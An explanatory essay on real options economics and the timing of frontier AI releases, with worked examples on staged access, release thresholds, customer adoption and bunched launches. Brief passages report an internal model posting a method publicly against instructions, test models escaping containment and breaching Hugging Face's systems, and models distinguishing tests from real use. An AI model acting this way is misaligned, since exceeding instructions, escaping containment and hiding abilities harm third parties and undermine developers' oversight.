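# Real options and the timing of frontier AI releases: why capabilities may be held back and then released in bursts

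## What a release decision involves

A company that has trained a new AI model has to decide when to release it, to whom, and how much of it to share. Economists study decisions like this, which are hard to undo and made while the facts are still coming in, with the theory of real options. They use it to explain why firms put off building factories and mines that already look profitable. The theory also suggests a possible reason for an AI developer to hold back a finished model for a while. If developers do this, new capabilities might reach the public in bursts.

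### From training to published weights

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. A general-purpose model can write text, produce code, analyse images and do many other jobs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make the best-known frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build them. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of data while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The connection strengths are numbers called weights, and anyone with the file of weights and enough computers can run the model. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. The whole process costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

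Training has no precise end. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them, and they keep updating a model after release. So a developer that delays a release is often still improving the model.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access (an app or website), access through the cloud or an API (a programming interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model), downloadable, and fully open. To analyze timing, we need to split "fully closed" in two, because it covers both a model that nobody uses and a model that the developer's own engineers use all day. The table follows the order in which a model might open up, though developers skip steps and many never publish weights.

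| Step | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | The people who train and test it | Nearly everything: it can retrain, shelve or delete the model | The money spent; damage from a test that goes wrong |
| Internal use | The company's own staff and software | Access | Methods and results that get out |
| Partner access | Chosen customers, testers, government bodies | Access | Whatever the partners have learned |
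| Public access through a product or API | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | Access, prices and limits; it can also repair the model for everyone at once | Harm already done; outputs that users have saved |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing | The model itself |

Use of a model inside the company that developed it is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls it a key source of both benefits and risks from frontier AI. It creates an internal-public gap, the difference between the best model a developer uses itself and the best one the public can use. Outsiders can rarely tell how wide that gap is. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to outside users, although what the company does with its models internally shapes the systems it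 will sell later.

A developer can switch internal access to a model off and on again, but it may not be able to undo what the model did in the meantime. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model, built to work alone for long periods, that misbehaved in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring, and let some staff back in. Before the pause, however, the model had posted a new training method to a public contest, against its instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other contestants had already seen the method, and they used it in a string of record-setting entries.

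Worse things can happen before release than a leaked method. In July 2026 it became known that OpenAI models under test had escaped their enclosure and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The harm occurred without any customer using the models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI accepted that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their abilities, and it also paused some training. Keeping a model from the public therefore doesn't make it harmless, and any argument for waiting has to account for what can go wrong in the meantime.

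Partner access is usually part of a staged release, in which a developer gives successively wider groups access to a model and decides at each stage whether to continue. One argument for this approach comes from computer security. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) uses game theory to compare a public release, which gives the model to attackers and defenders alike, with a head start for defenders that leaves attackers one model generation behind. In that analysis, welfare depends much more on the gap in capability between the two sides than on the absolute level of capability. If defenders use their head start to repair software, those repairs are also irreversible, which is a benefit.

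In a hosted public release, the developer keeps the model's weights on computers it controls. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) credits the researcher Toby Shevlane with the term "structured access" for this arrangement, which lets the developer enforce its rules, watch for misuse and revoke access. The developer can revoke access quickly. On June 12, 2026, a US export order barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off every user, and it restored access on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

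Taking a model away from paying customers for business reasons is harder. Anthropic had planned to drop one of those models, Fable 5, from its subscriptions and sell it only by usage, but it kept postponing the date and in July made the model a permanent part of its more expensive plans. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) attributed this to competition, chiefly from a new OpenAI model, because subscribers would not keep paying up to $200 a month for a plan without the company's best product. A release is therefore always technically reversible, but the developer may not be able to afford the business it would lose by reversing it.

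Hosted access is also partly irreversible, because users can keep a model's answers after the developer closes access. They can train another model on those answers, a technique called distillation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distillation works even when the original model's weights are secret, and researchers have used it to produce highly capable models from as few as 1,000 examples.

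A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all remaining control over it. Hosting platforms can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person who has downloaded the weights still has them and can train the safeguards away. The developer can release a repaired version but can't make anyone install it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this makes whatever a developer does before publishing weights more important.

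### What a developer does not know

A developer knows rather little about its model on the day training ends, and what it doesn't know changes from step to step. If it knew everything, it would have much less reason to delay the release.

When training ends, the main unknown is what the model can do. New abilities sometimes appear unpredictably, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-deployment test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. Some models can now tell a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may stay hidden during testing. More time and testing help reduce this uncertainty. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI judged that its Astra model might be able to carry out the most serious kinds of cyberattack on its own. By September 1, after further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the model could.

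Internal use shows how a model behaves over long, real tasks, but it shows much less about how well the safeguards will hold, since employees are mostly not trying to break them. Companies also hire people to attack their models before release, and they can measure the results. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's collection of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Such a collection cannot include tricks that nobody has thought of yet, some of which a few trusted partners will find and more of which a large public will find.

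A developer also learns about demand mainly from customers. Anthropic hesitated over keeping Fable 5 in its subscriptions. Its stated reason, Willison (2026) reported on July 12, was that it wanted a better idea of demand and of its own computing capacity before committing to a low price. When a developer publishes a model's weights, it doesn't know what other people will turn the model into, and it may never find out, because it cannot see what happens on their machines.

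At every step, the developer is also unsure how close rivals are to a comparable model and what governments will require. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, described a US order of June 2026 that set up federal vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before public release. Participation was voluntary, and officials had not finished working out the procedure. That same month, the administration's requests and restrictions limited OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models to small groups of trusted partners, so developers do not always choose the step themselves.

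### Releasing as a real option

A real option is the right, without the obligation, to take an action now or later when undoing it is costly or impossible. A firm with a patent, for example, may build a plant this year, next year or never. The simple rule of investing whenever the expected gains exceed the cost ignores the value of being able to build next year with better information, which the firm gives up if it builds today. According to the summary of the research in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a firm should therefore generally want more than a bare expected profit before it commits.

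The option value of waiting is what a developer gains by keeping the decision open until it knows more, before subtracting losses from the delay, such as missed sales or a shrinking lead. The release threshold is the value a release must reach before releasing now is better than waiting. Each step in the table has its own threshold and gives the developer information for the next step. OpenAI planned to release Astra's strongest cyber abilities in steps like these. According to Fortune (2026), the company would watch how a small group of testers used them, and open them to more people once it was confident of the balance between defensive benefit and misuse.

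*Pilot Early, Commit Late* is about organisations that buy AI rather than those that release it, but the buyers face the same problem. A firm can deploy today's AI at an irreversible cost, run a small pilot, or wait. A pilot costs something, but it shows the firm how AI would work in its own organisation and leaves the larger decision open. Waiting ties up no money and lets the firm see how far AI improves, but the firm learns nothing about its own organisation.

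A developer will learn about rivals and regulation over time, whether or not it releases a model. But it can learn about demand, and much of what it needs to know about safeguards, only from users. Withholding a model entirely therefore can't show how well its safeguards hold up in public use. For this kind of uncertainty, a small release is better than none, according to real options theory.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites the management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal, who argue that a decision made in stages is a real option only if it has a credible right to act later, a limited downside, and a real decision at the end. Each of these conditions may not hold for frontier AI. A rival or a regulator can take away the value of releasing later, or the right to do so. The Hugging Face breach is a reason to doubt that the downside of keeping a model in-house is limited. And if a company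 would go on to a full release whatever its testers found, its staged release involves no real decision at the end.

A strong objection to this approach is that most leading models reach the public as hosted services, which the developer can shut off, and there is little reason to hesitate over an action that is easy to undo. The case for waiting therefore rests on the items in the right-hand column of the table: harm done, methods disclosed, answers saved, and customers the company cannot risk disappointing. The theory favors release when these are minor, but it supports waiting much more strongly when the next step is publishing weights.

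*Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) builds this difference into a mathematical model of AI releases. The developer can make a cheap, reversible "patch" or a costly, less reversible "pivot", such as a new base model. Its best policy produces quiet spells broken by bursts of patches and, more rarely, by a pivot. Buhai proposes ways to check the model against developers' release notes. As it stands, the model shows that waiting could produce the rhythm people see in AI releases, but it doesn't establish that waiting is the actual cause.

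### Three things called bunching

Releases are bunched when they come closer together, or in larger steps, than they would if they were independent and steady. People use "bunched" for at least three patterns, which are easy to confuse.

A bundled release is a single launch in which one developer ships many gains, for example by holding back three rounds of improvement and releasing them as one model. Clustered releases are launches by several developers at about the same time. In the first week of September 2026, for instance, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra while Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models, according to Axios. One such week proves little, because with enough launches in a year, some will coincide by chance. A frontier jump is a sudden rise in the best capability available to the public from any developer.

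Any of these can happen without the other two. A developer that has fallen behind can bundle a year of work into one launch and only catch up with the leader, leaving the frontier where it was. Four companies can release minor updates in the same week without moving the frontier. And if a single training run goes unexpectedly well and the developer releases the result immediately, the frontier can jump even though nobody held anything back and no rival launched anything.

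Staged release makes all three harder to define, because the model has no single release date. Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying subscribers and API customers were to follow within days. Its strongest cyber abilities remained available only to a small group of testers. Whether the frontier jumped that week depends on which of these groups must have access for a release to count as public.

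This raises the questions of whether uncertainty and irreversibility give AI developers, and the organisations that use their models, good reason to wait, and whether waiting causes bursts of releases. Waiting can be justified without causing bursts. If every developer held every model for exactly three months, each release would come three months later, but the spacing between releases would not change. Waiting causes bursts only if the waits differ in length, several waits end at the same time, or gains accumulate during a wait and are released together.

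## Theory: why one lab or one customer may wait

In the simplest case, a developer with no rivals may hold back a finished model because it is unsure whether a release would turn out well and expects to know more later. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for projects such as canals, factories and power plants.

### One model, two dates

The developer can release its model today or one period from now. The release is equally likely to earn $200 million or lose $120 million. On average, releasing today is worth half of 200 minus half of 120, or $40 million. Under the ordinary rule of going ahead whenever the expected gain is positive, the developer should release today.

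Suppose, though, that the developer will learn the truth by the next period whether or not it has released anything, perhaps because a long safety test will have finished. If it waits, it will then release only in the good case. But the model will be older by then and customers may have gone elsewhere, so let a release in the next period have only a fraction d of the effect, good or bad, that it would have today. Waiting is then worth half of 200d, or 100d, which is more than 40 whenever d is above 0.4. So the developer should wait even if the delay halves the model's value.

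The benefit of waiting comes entirely from avoiding the bad release. If delay did not reduce the payoff (d = 1), waiting would be worth 100, which is 60 more than releasing today. That difference is the expected loss from a 50% chance of losing 120.

That benefit shrinks quickly if the developer can undo its mistake. If it can withdraw a bad release and lose only 20, releasing today is worth 100 minus 10, or 90, and waiting is better only if d is above 0.9. A hosted model that the developer can shut off may be close to this case, while publishing the weights is closer to the case with a loss of 120.

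The example also assumes a perfect test, which makes waiting look better than it is. If the test catches only half of the bad models, a developer that waits will still release a bad one a quarter of the time. Waiting is then worth 100d minus 30d, or 70d, and it beats releasing now only if d is above 0.57. Tests of frontier models do miss some problems, so developers gain less from a delay than the example suggests.

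### Learning by waiting and learning by release

Some facts about a model come out only when people use it. If release is the only way to learn them, a developer that waits knows no more next period than it does today. It can then expect 40d from a release, which is less than the 40 it can expect from releasing now, so waiting alone is never worthwhile.

A staged release can still be worthwhile. The developer opens the model to a tenth of its customers and finds out whether the release is good or bad. This first stage is worth a tenth of 40, or 4. If the news is good, the developer releases to everyone else in the next period, which adds half of 180d, or 90d, to the expected value. The total of 4 + 90d is greater than 40 when d is above 0.4, the same break-even point as before.

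That break-even point doesn't depend on the size of the first stage. Above it, a smaller first stage is always better, provided it still reveals the truth. A real developer has to weigh the lower risk of a small first stage against the chance that it reveals too little, as it might with only ten friendly testers.

The case for staging also depends on harm growing with the number of users, which it doesn't if one malicious customer in the first tenth can do all the damage. The bad case then brings the full loss of 120 immediately, so the staged release is worth only 90d − 50 and can never beat releasing to everyone. This is the case with published weights, because a malicious user needs only one download.

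| What the developer can learn and undo | Full release today | Alternative | Alternative is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the truth; a release is final | 40 | Wait: 100d | d > 0.4 |
| Time reveals the truth; withdrawing a bad release costs 20 | 90 | Wait: 100d | d > 0.9 |
| Time reveals half of the bad models; a release is final | 40 | Wait: 70d | d > 0.57 |
| Only release reveals the truth | 40 | Wait: 40d | Never |
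| Only release reveals the truth | 40 | Release to 10% first: 4 + 90d | d > 0.4 |
| Only release reveals the truth, and the first stage can do all the harm | 40 | Release to 10% first: 90d − 50 | Never |

In *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (1992), the economist Robert Pindyck drew the same distinction for large construction projects. He separated technical uncertainty, which a firm resolves only by doing the work, from uncertainty about the prices of labor and materials, which change whether or not the firm is building.

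Technical uncertainty can favor starting a project now, while price uncertainty can favor waiting. In Pindyck's example of technical uncertainty, a project worth $2.80 when finished needs $1 now, and there is an even chance that it will then need another $4. Its expected cost is $3, more than it is worth, but the firm should still start because it can quit if it learns that the second phase is necessary. That plan is worth half of $2.80, minus the first $1, or 40 cents. In his example of price uncertainty, a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next period, with even odds. Building now earns 20 cents, while waiting and building only if the cost falls earns 60 cents on average.

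Uncertainty therefore favors waiting when it concerns a coming regulation, but not when it concerns how the public will use a model. Pindyck mentions a third choice, an engineering study that reduces technical uncertainty before construction begins. Hiring people to attack a model before its release serves the same purpose, and the more they find, the less the developer has to learn from its customers.

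### Why bad news counts for more than good news

Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983) states the trade-off in general terms. An investor who commits early earns extra returns but gives up the information that waiting would have brought. Under the rule in the working-paper version, Bernanke (1980), an investor should commit only if the cost of delay is greater than the probability that the commitment will soon prove to be a mistake, multiplied by the expected size of the mistake.

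The possible good news does not appear in that rule. Economists call this the bad-news principle. For a given current return, only the severity of the possible bad news affects whether to invest now. Maoz (2004) explains why in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. If good news arrives, the investor collects the subsequent profits whether it invested early or waited. Investing early and waiting then differ only in what happens before the news.

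The release example illustrates the principle if the delay costs a flat 30 instead of a share of the model's value. Releasing today is worth 40, and waiting is worth 100 minus 30, or 70. If the good outcome is ten times better, releasing today is worth 940 and waiting is worth 970, so waiting is still better by 30. But if the good outcome stays at its original value and the bad outcome costs 40 instead of 120, releasing today is worth 80 and waiting is still worth 70, so the developer should release.

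For AI releases, though, a flat cost of delay is doubtful, because a developer that delays a very successful product probably loses more than one that delays a dud. With d back in the example and a good outcome of 2,000, waiting requires d to be above 0.94, so the size of the good news matters a great deal. The principle is still a useful check on the common argument that large possible benefits justify releasing now. They do so only if a delay would destroy part of them.

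Bernanke's analysis also implies that a developer has no reason to wait if nobody expects the uncertainty to clear up soon, because it would learn nothing by waiting. The analysis also makes a stronger case for caution with newer kinds of project. Bernanke illustrates this by comparing an investor's beliefs to an urn of marbles, white for favorable evidence and black for unfavorable. Each new observation adds one marble. If 60% of the marbles are white, one more black marble lowers that share to about 55% in an urn of ten but hardly changes it in an urn of 1,000. The investor with ten marbles should commit less for now, since the next few observations could change its beliefs. Bernanke's investor can add to its commitment later but can't reduce it, much like a developer that finds it easier to widen access than to narrow it.

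### Quasi-option value

Environmental economists reached a similar result about a decade before Bernanke. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analyzed projects that would permanently destroy a natural area. They showed that a planner who only compares average benefits with average costs will build too often, even if the planner doesn't dislike risk. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) uses the example of a canal through Everglades National Park. The government can build a postponed canal later, but it can't restore the park, so it should build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

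Quasi-option value is what the planner gains from being able to use later information if it keeps the choice open. The "quasi" distinguishes it from "option value", which Burton Weisbrod used in 1964 to mean what people would pay to keep a park or a railway line available in case they ever wanted to use it.

In the release example, a developer that waits and learns the truth expects 100d, while one that waits and learns nothing expects 40d. The quasi-option value is the difference, 60d. Waiting is better only if this exceeds 40 − 40d, the loss from postponing an uninformed release. The two are equal at d = 0.4, where both are 24.

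The calculation depends on whose losses count. For the canal, the government counts the public's loss of the park. A company counts only its own losses. If a bad release causes losses of 20 for the company and 100 for everyone else, the company will release at some values of d where a planner counting all 120 would wait. A government deciding whether to allow a release therefore faces the same kind of choice with different numbers.

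### How high the threshold can go

Real developers don't choose between just two dates. The standard theory lets them act at any moment while the value of acting rises and falls. McDonald and Siegel (1986) solved this problem, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the solution standard in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The release threshold is

V*/I = b/(b − 1), where

b = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √[((r − δ)/σ² − 1/2)² + 2r/σ²]

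V is what a release would be worth today, and V* is the value V must reach before releasing beats waiting. I is the cost the developer can't recover after release. r is the interest rate. σ (sigma) is volatility, the typical size of the yearly swings in V, so 0.2 means swings of about 20%. δ (delta) is the yearly cost of delay as a share of V, including lost sales and the aging of the model. b combines r, σ and δ into a measure of how heavily to discount a distant target.

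In the 1982 version of McDonald and Siegel's derivation, the developer picks a target value C and releases when V first reaches it. A higher target gives a larger gain, C − I, but takes longer to reach and may never be reached. On average, a dollar received on that day is worth (V/C)^b today, so the developer chooses C to maximize (C − I) × (V/C)^b.

If b = 2 and V and I are both 100, an immediate release earns nothing. A target of 150 is worth 50 × 4/9 and a target of 300 is worth 200 × 1/9, both about 22. The best target is 200, which is worth 100 × 1/4, or 25. The developer should therefore wait until V reaches twice the cost, and the right to wait is worth 25.

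With an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly cost of delay (δ) | Volatility (σ) | b | Threshold (V*/I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 9.9 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 24.1 | 1.04 |
| 0.50 | 0.8 | 2.49 | 1.7 |

At a volatility of 0.2, which McDonald and Siegel say is about that of the stock market, a release must be worth twice its unrecoverable cost to justify going ahead now. At 0.8, it must be worth almost ten times that cost. But these figures assume that delay forfeits only 4% of a release's value a year (δ = 0.04), a rate that might suit a copper mine but is certainly too low for a frontier model. If δ is 0.5, the value of releasing falls on average to about 63% of its starting level within a year, and the threshold at a volatility of 0.8 drops from 9.9 to 1.7 times the unrecoverable cost. Fast obsolescence therefore removes most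 of the reason to wait, even when the future is very uncertain.

McDonald and Siegel also considered sudden obsolescence, in which another innovator brings out something better and the value drops to zero. They showed that the chance of this has the same effect as a higher interest rate. Adding a yearly risk of 0.5, or one such event every two years on average, to the 9.9 case lowers the threshold to about 2.1. How rivals respond to one another is a separate problem.

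The formula is easy to misapply to AI, first by counting too much in I. I should include only the unrecoverable costs of the release itself, such as those of harm for which the developer will be held responsible. The hundreds of millions of dollars spent on training don't count, because that money is gone whether or not the developer releases the model. For a modest update to a hosted model, I may be very small, so even a threshold of ten times I would be low.

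The formula also assumes that the developer knows what a release is worth today and is unsure only about how that value will change. Often, though, a developer doesn't know what its model can do or how people will misuse it. The two-date example fits this case better because it includes a hidden truth. If the developer can learn that truth only by releasing, raising σ to account for the uncertainty wrongly favors waiting, since Pindyck's result is that this kind of uncertainty favors starting. The thresholds in the table therefore show which forces matter and roughly how much, but they aren't estimates for an actual model.

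### The customer's choice

Rapid progress can push a lab to release a model while giving the organisations that would use it a reason to wait. An unreleased model loses value as other developers' models improve, but those same improvements let a customer who waits buy something better.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late*, the September 2026 paper on firms that buy AI, models the customer's decision over two periods. A firm's earnings from AI depend on the quality of the best available AI, which the paper calls the frontier, multiplied by the firm's own ability to use it. The firm can deploy, run a pilot or wait. If it deploys, it earns money at once and learns by doing, but it benefits from only part of later progress, because swapping in a new model means redoing some of the work. A pilot earns nothing yet but raises the firm's ability to use AI. A firm that pilots or waits sees the next frontier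 before deciding whether to deploy fully.

The share of later progress that an installed system captures is crucial. That share is high when the firm can easily change the system's models, and the paper calls this modularity. The next table uses the paper's illustrative values, with today's frontier set at 1. The first row applies the paper's formula to a case the paper doesn't list.

| Expected frontier next period | Share of progress captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait | Best choice |
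|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.2 | −0.174 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Wait |
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 | Deploy |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Pilot |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 | Deploy |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Pilot |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 | Deploy |

Deployment is the best choice when the firm can earn a lot today or when its system will keep up with later models. A pilot is better than waiting exactly when it costs less than the value the firm expects it to add to the later decision. With an expected frontier of 1.8, the firm should pay up to 0.223 for the pilot, which costs 0.12. With an expected frontier of 1.4, the same pilot is worth only 0.017, because the firm will probably never use what it learns from it. Waiting is then the best choice unless the system is modular.

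When uncertainty about the frontier rises but the average stays the same, pilots and waiting become more attractive, because a firm that hasn't committed can take advantage of a surprisingly good frontier and ignore a disappointing one. The value of deployment does not change, because it depends only on the average.

The paper also describes an "AI waiting paradox," in which faster expected progress makes AI more valuable but can make deploying it today less attractive. In the example, the firm's ability is 0.8 now and would be 1.0 after it deployed. If later deployment has an even chance of being worthwhile, faster progress favors waiting whenever the installed system would capture less than 40% of that progress.

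Moderate progress strengthens the case for immediate deployment, but very fast progress weakens it because the pilot becomes so valuable. For immediate deployment to be the best choice, a system has to capture about 66% of progress when the expected frontier is 1.4, 48% when it is 1.8, and 73% when it is 2.4.

A continuous-time version of the model uses McDonald and Siegel's threshold formula. With the paper's illustrative values, a fully modular firm should adopt when the frontier is about 41% as advanced as a firm with no modularity would need.

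These numbers come from inputs the author chose, not from data on firms. The model treats modularity as free, although building it takes time and money. It also leaves out competition between adopters, which might make them lose more by waiting. The author works at an investment firm that specialises in AI and business software, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that, and anyone can check the algebra.

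### Skipping a generation

A customer also has to decide how often to switch. Suppose a new generation of AI arrives each year for four years. Each generation adds another 6 to the customer's yearly earnings, and each switch costs 10. A customer that buys all four generations earns 6, 12, 18 and 24, or 60 in total, and pays 40, which leaves 20. A customer that buys only the second and fourth earns 0, 12, 12 and 24, or 48 in total, and pays 20, which leaves 28. Skipping is better here even without uncertainty. If a switch costs only 2, buying every generation is better because it leaves 52 rather than 44.

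In 1997, Steven Grenadier and Allen Weiss added uncertainty to this problem in *Investment in Technological Innovations*. In their model, a firm doesn't know when the next generation will arrive or how good it will be. Its best plan may be to buy every generation, to skip one and buy the next, to buy once and stop, or to wait for the new generation and then buy the old one. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* points out that, in their analysis, what a firm learns from adopting one generation also affects its later choices. A firm that skips too often may find the next generation harder to use.

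A developer has another reason to think about timing when customers find it hard to switch models, because many of them will ignore a small improvement however early it comes. Customers who can switch by changing one line in a configuration file have no reason to skip a release. The theory therefore predicts more skipping among customers that have built a model deeply into their work than among people who pick one from a menu.

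### Is a staged release really an option?

All of this assumes that a company will stop investing if the news is bad. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that companies often won't, and that many step-by-step investments therefore aren't real options. Investing in stages limits a company's losses only if the company can bring itself to quit.

Their argument begins with financial options, whose holders wait and watch. A share's price moves without the holder's help, everyone can see it, and the option expires on a fixed date. Companies developing a technology "act and see" instead. Their own work changes what the project is worth, which makes it hard to say when the project has failed, a problem Adner and Levinthal call the impossibility of proving failure. A project that misses a technical goal might reach it with more time, and one that some customers dislike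 might appeal to others. Because the project has no expiry date, the company can always make a case for trying again.

People inside the company make stopping harder still. An executive with twenty projects sees each one as an option, but the managers of a single project have their careers tied to it. Adner and Levinthal describe these managers as "being the option". Managers at one high-technology firm told the researchers about a "death row" of projects that the company had formally recognized as needing to end but repeatedly spared.

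The argument applies well to AI models. If a model fails a safety test, its developer can retrain it, add a filter, or sell it to a narrower set of customers, so no single result proves that the model is unfit for release. The testers may also work alongside people who have spent a year on the model.

In the release example, a release to 10% of customers is worth 4 + 90d only because the developer stops when the news is bad. If there is only an even chance that it would stop, the break-even value of d rises from 0.4 to 0.57, the same as with a test that misses half of the bad models. If the developer would go ahead whatever it learned, the staged release is worth 4 + 36d, and releasing to everyone today is always better because staging delays the full release without preventing any harm.

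Adner and Levinthal's remedy is to set the goals, deadline and stopping conditions before the project starts. They admit that a firm that sticks to its conditions will sometimes abandon a project just as it unexpectedly produces something valuable. They conclude that options reasoning suits well-defined investments, such as a foreign factory or a technology license, better than it suits open-ended development.

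Several scholars replied in the same year. In *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow object that quitting is only one kind of flexibility. A firm can also shrink a project, redirect it or design it to have other uses. They add that conditions fixed at the start reflect what the firm knew when it knew least. In one of their examples, a team had planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services. After adopting options reasoning, it aimed first at small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it then was. The company later closed the venture and folded the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had committed less.

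Zardkoohi (2004), in *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?*, argues that continued investment in failing projects occurs mostly outside unregulated, profit-seeking companies. Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, accept that managers have biases but expect organisations to develop rules of thumb that counter them, because organisations that ignore valuable options do worse over time.

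In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) object that the replies treat a strategic problem as a matter of good management. A firm can't have both strict rules for stopping and complete freedom to follow up whatever it discovers. In *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, Adner (2007) adds that continuing can be rational even after bad news, and calls this rational escalation. Suppose a project will cost 100 and should bring in 120. After spending 60, the firm learns that the project will bring in only 70. It would never have started on those terms, but spending the last 40 to get 70 still makes sense.

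A finished AI model is an extreme case of this, since the developer has already paid nearly all of the development cost. Bad commercial news will therefore rarely stop a release. News of serious harm still could, because the developer can avoid that harm by not releasing the model.

McGrath and colleagues' point about flexibility has some force for AI releases, because a developer can release most of a model and hold back one dangerous ability rather than scrap the whole model. OpenAI did this with Astra's strongest cyber skills. But this works only if the developer would actually hold the ability back when testers report bad findings, so Adner and Levinthal's problem still applies on a smaller scale. Their remedy also seems less restrictive here than in open-ended research, since a company can write down which test results would stop a release without limiting what its researchers explore.

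The disagreement also affects how to read the evidence. A staged release doesn't show that a company was using options reasoning, because many other things make companies expand in steps, including ordinary caution and a shortage of computers. Adner and Levinthal suggest looking at abandoned projects instead, since firms that manage real options should abandon more projects, and abandon them earlier, than other firms do. Folta (2005), in *Are Real Options "Real"?*, urged researchers to agree on what would count as a real-option effect before claiming to have found one. Chintakananda, McIntyre and Tong (2024), in *Real Options*, still reported open questions about the strategic value of real options and when managers should use them.

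## Theory: how waiting can turn into bursts

If a developer holds every model for the same length of time, its releases come later but no closer together. A high release threshold can therefore explain delays but not bursts.

Unrelated waits of different lengths don't produce bursts either. Suppose several developers together finish about one model a month, at random moments, and hold each one for a random time. Probability theory shows that the release dates are then exactly as random as the finishing dates. If the developers instead finish models at regular intervals, random waits make the releases less regular, but never more bunched than random dates. The remaining possible causes of bursts are waits that end together and gains that accumulate during a wait.

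### A fixed cost for every release

Developers have a reason to save up improvements when each release has a fixed cost. Before a launch, a developer runs safety tests, writes documentation, prepares its servers and often pays for publicity. It has to do most of this whether the new model is slightly or much better than the old one.

Let capability inside the company grow by g units a month. Each release costs K, and each unit of capability that customers can't yet use costs the developer c a month in lost sales. If the developer releases every T months, its release costs average K/T a month. Unreleased capability climbs from zero to gT and then drops back to zero, so it averages gT/2, and holding it back costs cgT/2 a month. The developer therefore chooses T to minimize

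K/T + cgT/2

A longer interval spreads the cost of releasing over more months but leaves more capability idle. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/cg), with a jump of gT = √(2Kg/c) at each release.

Shops use the same formula to decide how much stock to order at a time. Some examples:

| Cost per release (K) | Growth per month (g) | Monthly loss per unit held back (c) | Months between releases (T) | Jump at each release |
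|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

When growth doubles, releases become more frequent and larger. Faster progress can therefore make each launch look more dramatic even if developers are no more cautious than before. If the cost of a release instead falls to a quarter of its previous level, the developer releases twice as often and each jump is half as big. This fits the difference between a small update to a hosted model, which costs little to ship, and a new base model, which needs a full round of tests.

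This derivation involves no uncertainty. A developer that knew exactly how good its model was and how customers would react would still save up improvements. Bundled releases are therefore poor evidence that a company is waiting for information.

The formula is also a weaker guide to exact release dates than it seems. With the values in the table's top row, the best interval is four months, which costs the developer a total of 4 a month. Releasing every three months costs 4.17 a month, and every five months 4.10. Because moving a launch a month earlier or later adds so little cost, a minor consideration, such as a conference or a rival's announcement, may settle the date.

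Fixed costs alone don't make the public frontier jump. Suppose four equally good developers each release every four months and improve by four units each time. If they release in different months, each month brings a model one unit better than the last. The frontier then climbs by one unit a month, although customers who use only one developer's models see jumps of four. The frontier moves in jumps of four only if all four developers release in the same month.

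### One event that ends several waits

Developers may release together because they were all waiting to learn the same thing, such as how a pending regulation would turn out or whether a new kind of model was safe to sell.

The threshold formula for a single firm roughly shows the size of the effect. For a model that loses value quickly (a yearly cost of delay of 0.5), a release must be worth 1.7 times its unrecoverable cost when volatility is 0.8, but only 1.04 times when volatility is 0.2. Suppose a government publishes a long-awaited rule that removes enough uncertainty to lower volatility from 0.8 to 0.2. Every finished model worth between 1.04 and 1.7 times its unrecoverable cost then meets the threshold for release on the same day. The formula assumes constant volatility, so comparing the thresholds before and after the rule only approximates the effect, but the direction is clear.

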